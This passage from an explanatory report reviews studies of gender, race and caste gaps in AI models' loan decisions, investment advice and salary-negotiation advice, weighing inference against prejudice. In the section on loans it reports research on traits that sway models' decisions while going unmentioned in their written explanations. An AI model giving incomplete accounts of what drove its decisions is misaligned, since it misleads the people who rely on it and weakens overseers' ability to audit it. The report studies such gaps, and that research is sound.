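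The experiment shows that amplifying information associated with race can change a decision, but not that the information changed decisions at its normal strength, where approvals were practically equal. Adding 40 times a difference that makes up about 1% of a layer's activity is a large disturbance, which no ordinary application would cause.

The internal difference therefore shows that the model distinguishes between two sets of names, which is not in itself a belief or a preference. A lender can know that an applicant is Black without believing that Black borrowers are riskier or disliking them. Amplifying the difference might have caused refusals through a belief, by lowering the model's estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. Or it might have made refusal more likely without changing the estimate, as a learned prejudice would. Researchers could test this by amplifying the difference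 while asking the model for the applicant's chance of repaying, and checking whether the estimate falls by enough to explain the refusals.

Gemma's ordinary decisions in this test contained no measurable race gap for either theory to explain, whatever information about race the model represents. A bank that changes the prompt or trains the model further should repeat the audit, because either change might let that information influence decisions again.

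### Loans to women and men

Bowen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo for gender differences. The model approved women 0.5 percentage points more often than men and offered them practically the same interest rate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Later models often favour women slightly. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for traits that affect a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its written explanation. One language model suggests traits that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone, and writes two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without. The program then compares the tested model's decisions on the two versions, and discards a trait if the model's explanations cite it in more than 30% of the cases where the decisions differ.

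Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. In five models, the approval rate was 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher for women than for men.

| Model | Women's lead in loan approvals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7 to 2.8 points |
| QwQ-32B | 2.2 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 to 1.7 points |

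The ranges come from different ways of changing the applicant's gender. The test found no significant gender effect for Claude Sonnet 4. It discarded gender for Gemma 3 27B because the model had discussed gender in its reasoning.

Across loans, hiring and university admissions, Arcuschin and colleagues detected 22 gender effects, all favouring women. These are not 22 independent findings, because the count includes several variations on the same comparison. It also excludes effects that the models openly discussed, so it would miss a model that refused women and gave their gender as the reason.

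Claude Sonnet 4 also approved loans up to 6 points more often for applicants presented as belonging to an ethnic minority, and QwQ-32B did so about 2 points more often. Bowen and colleagues found the opposite in models from 2024. The change resembles the one between older and newer models in hiring, but no study has run the same loan files through both generations. The age of the models may not be the only cause, because the later models also reasoned before answering, while GPT-4 Turbo had to reply with two numbers.

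Accurate inference could explain a small lead for women, because women were slightly safer borrowers than men with similar records in the online loans that Coots and colleagues studied. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B favoured women in all three tasks, and a belief about loan repayment can't explain who gets a job interview or a university place. A general bonus for women would explain these models' results more simply, though a separate favourable belief for each task could also explain them. The models' estimates of repayment could show which explanation is right, but Arcuschin and colleagues didn't ask for them.

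A newer audit, *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026), points the same way. It tested six "decision models", which are built to return the probability of each possible answer for other software to act on. The test covered 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, including loans, visas and transplants, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. The sixth model's difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

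Changing a man to a woman changed the most likely answer in between 1% and 3.5% of cases, and the changes didn't all favour women. The model was confident about both answers in only one of these cases, by the standard that developers suggest for acting on an answer. Gender therefore mattered mostly where the model was close to undecided. Havinga notes that an earlier study using the same decisions found that Claude 2, a model from 2023, tended to favour women. The results combine loans with other decisions, so they don't show how large the gap is in lending.

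Unlike some other audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which included consumer credit, found no significant difference between women and men, though it could have missed a gap of a point or two.

None of these audits establishes a gap against women in current models' loan decisions. The differences they do find are small and usually favour women. The audits are weaker evidence about lending by actual banks, because most used invented applicants and short prompts, and none checked whether the women and men the models approved repaid their loans.

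## Evidence from investment and salary advice

When recent models choose job candidates or approve loans, the small gender gaps mostly favour women, but the gaps in the advice models give often favour men. In several audits, models told women to put less of their money into shares than men, or to ask for a lower salary for the same job. A general tendency to favour women would explain many of the hiring and lending results, but not this pattern. Statistical discrimination might explain it, because an adviser has to guess things about a client that a lender doesn't need to know.

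### Guessing what a client wants

Unlike a lender, an adviser doesn't rank clients or turn them away. The right investment plan depends on how much risk the client can bear, when they will need the money and what they want it for. The right salary request depends on what employers would pay. If the client doesn't mention these things, the adviser has to make assumptions, and may use the average for the client's group.

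Phelps's formula describes this guess if q stands for risk tolerance instead of capacity to repay. A woman who says only that she has $10,000 to invest gives no signal of her risk tolerance, so the estimate equals the average for women.

Even a small difference between the group averages can change the advice. In a standard rule from portfolio theory, due to the economist Robert Merton, the share of savings that a person should hold in risky assets is

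share = expected extra return / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If the rule gives 60% for a man, an adviser who thinks women are 3% more risk-averse will recommend about 58% to a woman in the same position.

Recommending a lower allocation to shares isn't worse treatment in itself because, although a client with too few shares misses out on growth, one with too many may sell in a panic when prices fall. Advice has no direct equivalent of the repayment records that lenders can use to check their predictions, so researchers would need to compare recommendations with clients' actual preferences to find out whether an adviser's guesses are accurate.

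Advisers also have less excuse than lenders for relying on a group average, because they can ask clients about their risk preferences. Clients gain nothing by misleading an adviser about risk, whereas loan applicants have a reason to exaggerate their chance of repaying. Yet *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice*, by Eyting, Hett and colleagues, reports that human advisers rely too much on group stereotypes and too little on the individual's risk preferences. The Italian pension advisers recommended fewer shares to women without believing that women tolerated less risk, so a gap in advice need not come from a guess about the client's risk tolerance.

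### One word in a request for investment advice

Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, sent 33 widely used models from five vendors prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, which invest in company shares. The gap persisted across vendors, older and newer models, and simpler and more complex ones. If shares earn five percentage points a year more than safer assets, this gap would leave a woman who invests a lump sum with about 3% less than a man after 40 years.

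When Foltyn and Olsson gave the models more information about the investor, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. The table shows what Phelps's formula predicts if the whole gap comes from inference, and what would happen if 0.6 points of it were a fixed prejudice.

| Reliability of what the client says about risk | Gap if it is all inference | Gap if 0.6 points are prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
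| 0.5 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 0 points | 0.6 points |

The gap shrinks in both columns, which suggests that inference caused at least part of it. This is better evidence than a shrinking gap in loan approvals would be, because a constant penalty looks smaller near 0% or 100%, and most recommended portfolios aren't close to 0% or 100% in shares. But a detailed prompt may also lead a model to a standard answer, such as 60% in shares for anyone with moderate risk tolerance, which would remove any small adjustment, whether it came from a belief or a prejudice.

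The remaining gap has several possible causes. A few extra facts don't settle how much risk a person can bear, so even an accurate adviser would give the group average some weight. The models may also exaggerate how much men and women differ, or use only the differences that fit a stereotype. For example, they may leave out that women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer, which could be a reason to hold more shares. Finally, the models may imitate what advisers usually tell women, which could be a learned prejudice.

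### When the client states her risk tolerance

If the models use a client's sex to guess risk tolerance, the gap should disappear once the client states their risk tolerance. Two experiments with more detailed profiles found no general penalty for women.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 investors who differed in risk preferences, home country, interest in sustainability, investment experience and gender. They found no evidence of gender discrimination.

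*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested three newer models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model received 1,000 profiles five times and chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares each time. The profiles stated risk tolerance, time horizon, goal, income, age, family situation, employment type, gender and ethnicity. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the largest effects.

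Gender had no detectable effect on the portfolios recommended by GPT 5.5 or Gemini. With Claude, women's odds of getting a riskier portfolio were 1.44 times those of men. For example, Claude had a 17% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio to a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000. The odds ratio implies a 23% chance for a woman with the same profile.

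The null results are informative because the study could have detected a large penalty. Even at the unfavourable end of GPT 5.5's margin of error, a woman on the border between two portfolios would have a 45% chance of getting the riskier one, instead of 50%. That would put about 1.4 percentage points less of her money in shares on average, and the effect would be smaller for most clients, who weren't on a border. But the regressions treated a model's five answers to the same profile as independent, even though they were nearly always identical. The true margins of error are wider as a result, and the evidence that Claude favours riskier portfolios for women is weaker than it looks.

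The same problem affects the study's one result on ethnicity. Gemini gave Black, Hispanic and Asian clients slightly more cautious portfolios than White clients. Their odds of getting a riskier portfolio were about a third lower. The profiles already stated risk tolerance, horizon and income, so the difference is hard to explain as a guess about those facts, though it may be due to chance. The other two models showed no detectable effect of ethnicity.

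Together with the shrinking gap that Foltyn and Olsson found, these results fit the theory that models use sex to fill in missing information about risk. The experiments used different models and questions, which limits the comparison. A model may also respond to a form that lists gender and ethnicity beside income as if it were a fairness test.

### The prompts that men and women write

People ask chatbots for advice in their own words. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and request advice on spending and investing. Screening left prompts from 952 people.

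The researchers then simulated people's financial lives. At each age, the program chose a prompt written by someone similar to the simulated person in age, income and employment status, and replaced the amounts in it with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 wrote the advice, a second model turned it into amounts to save and invest, and the simulated person saved and invested those amounts. The researchers ran the simulation once with prompts written by women and once with prompts written by men, using the same wages, job losses and market returns.

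Average wealth at 60 was $60,000 (4.1%) lower with women's prompts. The advice on saving was nearly the same, but the average share of wealth in equities was 2.94 percentage points lower.

The prompts differed in more than the writer's sex, so this isn't a group gap of the kind a correspondence audit measures. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt, credit unions, safe investments such as certificates of deposit (fixed-term savings accounts), and their own gender.

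To separate the effect of a prompt's wording from that of the writer's stated gender, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. They did the same with race, using prompts that didn't mention it. The table shows, in percentage points, how these additions affected the single-year change in the share of savings that the model recommended for diversified equity funds.

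| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the prompt | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| Black and White people | +0.66 | +0.03 |
| Asian and White people | −0.65 | −0.16 |

The writers' wording accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gender effect of 1.5 points, and the label for one-third. These proportions don't apply to the 4.1% difference in wealth, which built up over decades and came from prompts without added labels.

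A model that recommends fewer shares to someone who asks about certificates of deposit is responding to what that person wrote, not to a group average. But the wording is an imperfect signal, because the writer may want safety or may not know about cheap index funds. Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also led to less investment in shares, by 1.64 percentage points on average. If women's wording partly reflects less financial knowledge or confidence, the model may wrongly treat that as a wish to avoid risk. Advisers at the German bank in *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* seem to have made the reverse guess, using a client's sex as a sign of her financial sophistication.

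Some of the effect of wording may also be a hidden response to gender. In an earlier experiment, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (*Implicit bias in LLMs*, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave less risky advice to people whose profession implied that they were women. But professions also differ in pay and job security, so gender may not have been the reason.

Not all of the 4.1% should be counted as a loss. Shares earn more on average because they are riskier, and a woman who prefers a steadier return may be content to end up with less. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice every year for decades.

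Only the label effect of 0.54 points is a group gap. It is smaller than the 1.8 points that Foltyn and Olsson measured. We would expect this if real prompts contain more information about the client, but the two studies also measured the gap differently. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may use gender to infer risk preferences or the risk of losing a job, but say that it may equally be reproducing a stereotype. Either way, they consider gender a coarse signal and would prefer the model's output to disclose such inferences to users.

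The label "I am Black" had almost no effect, and the margin of error rules out an effect as large as that of "I am a woman". A model that drew on every group average it had learned would probably respond to race too, since race is related to wealth and job security in the United States. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the model more strictly against treating people differently by race than by gender. If so, the model may have learned averages by race that its training keeps it from using. The result also doesn't rule out a response to subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect.

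A user would be unlikely to notice either gender effect. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended share in equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports on a University of Georgia study that also found chatbots' financial advice inconsistent.

### A model that guesses the client's wealth

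Unlike these studies, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) recorded what the model assumed about each client. Mahajan collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to identical requests for financial advice from invented people in India. The descriptions of these people varied in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence, but never stated their finances. The model had to estimate each client's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following its advice.

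Adding the three amounts together, Mahajan reports that GPT-4o assumed men had 60.1% more than comparable women before any advice, and 46.8% more afterwards. The averages in her tables imply smaller gaps, of about 48% and 38%:

| Average total in rupees | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 277,000 | 187,000 | 90,000 |
| After the advice | 369,000 | 267,000 | 102,000 |

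By these averages, almost nine-tenths of the final difference existed before the advice could have any effect. This is the most direct sign of inference in the research on advice, because the word "woman" changed the model's estimate of the client and not just its recommendation. Women also more often got suggestions about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, while men more often got suggestions about investing and starting a business. Someone with less money has good reason to save cautiously, so the lower estimates might explain part of the difference in advice. But the model produced its estimates and its advice in the same response, and may have generated figures to suit the advice.

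The estimates weren't necessarily accurate, and they can't be checked against what the clients really owned because the clients were invented. Mahajan found that the model's estimates for different places correlated with outside measures of prosperity, such as each state's economic output per person. This shows that GPT-4o had learned something about which parts of India are richer, but not that it had learned how much men and women with the same education and job own.

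The results on caste are a reason for doubt. Before the advice, the model's average total was about 197,000 rupees for people in the General category, who don't belong to an officially disadvantaged group. It was 134,000 for the Other Backward Classes and about 107,000 for each of the Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes. When the prompt didn't mention caste, the average was 233,000, higher than for any of the four groups. An accurate estimate for someone of unknown caste should lie between the groups' averages, unless people who leave out their caste tend to be richer.

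According to the study's summary, naming the client's district reduced the gender gap after advice to 7.9%, but the averages for those clients imply a gap of about 47%. Because of this discrepancy, and because all of those clients were young, the 7.9% figure can't show that better information replaces guesses based on sex.

### How much pay to ask for

An adviser helping someone prepare for a salary negotiation also has to guess some facts. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) used 86,000 queries to test what models recommend to equally qualified men and women. In 6,000 of these, candidates for three kinds of professional job stated their gender and asked for advice in an open-ended way. In response, the models recommended a salary $2,408 higher for men than for women.

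The other 80,000 queries were split equally among four models and conveyed gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men, by $5,820 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. Born and colleagues warn that the average depends heavily on how much weight each model gets. Without Claude, it would be about $2,450.

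Older models also gave women lower salary advice. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four of them what starting salary specialists in Denver should request. They compared answers for people of different sex, ethnicity and migrant status, and 28% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The figures for women were often substantially lower than those for men.

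The models in that study don't seem to have treated women as generally less competent. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models to mark answers to exam questions, the significant differences all favoured women, even when the answers were wrong. Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar contrast in hiring, where models rated women as more qualified but mostly offered them slightly less money. A lower estimate of women's ability therefore probably doesn't explain the salary advice, but an estimate of what women usually earn might.

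If the models were all drawing accurately on the same real pay gap, their recommendations for men and women should differ by similar amounts. The candidates, jobs and labour market were the same for all four models, but Claude's gap was ten times as large as Llama's. Part of this difference may reflect how widely each model's answers varied in general. But the gaps still ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the answers, and this fourfold difference is too large for all four models to have applied the same accurate estimate. The models could share an estimate of women's pay but differ in how far their training stops them from using it. Some may instead have inaccurate estimates, or tend to give women lower figures whatever their estimates. Born and colleagues didn't ask the models what they expected men and women to earn, so their results can't separate these explanations.

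Even an accurate estimate of women's average pay would be a poor basis for a salary request. Suppose employers would pay anyone up to $160,000 for a job, but men usually ask for $156,000 and women for $150,000, and both get what they ask for. A model that predicts women will earn $6,000 less would be accurate, but using that prediction to advise a woman to ask for $150,000 would cost her $10,000. A good adviser would estimate the most the employer is willing to pay, which in this example is the same for both sexes.

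Accurate inference could justify different advice if employers paid women less, or were more likely to withdraw an offer when a woman asked for more. Asking for less might then protect some women from losing the job, but it would also pass the employers' discrimination on to them. Women who followed the advice would earn less, which would make the prediction look correct, as in Arrow's theory. The size of this effect is unknown because the study didn't observe any negotiations.

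### Parental leave for her, stock options for him

Born and colleagues also had the four models rank 25 negotiable items, from salary increases to parental leave, for a candidate. The prompts contained no information about family or preferences. The table shows the odds of a high ranking for women divided by the odds for men, so a figure above 1 means that the models gave the item more priority for women.

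| Item | Odds for women relative to men |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

The models gave significantly higher priority to ten items for women and to fourteen for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. The researchers then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a family's main earner or its main carer. The more strongly people associated an item with the main carer, the less priority the models tended to give it for men (correlation −0.71).

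This shows that the models' advice follows traditional roles, but not why. Women may on average care more about flexible work, in which case the models could be predicting real preferences. Born and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination whether or not the average is accurate. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the models' averages are accurate. The ratings can't settle this because they measure what people associate with earners and carers, not what male and female candidates want. Researchers would need to ask candidates about their own priorities and look at the items on which those differ from the stereotype.

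The salary advice may be connected to these priorities. If a model assumes that a woman would give up some pay for flexible hours, it might recommend a lower salary. The salary gap should then shrink when the candidate says she doesn't need flexible hours, but it would remain if the model simply gave women lower figures.

Candidates' preferences can also change with the advice they get. Born and colleagues cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when they understood the long-term cost in pay. A model that bases its advice on women's average preference and doesn't mention this cost may encourage a woman to accept terms she would reject if she knew the cost.
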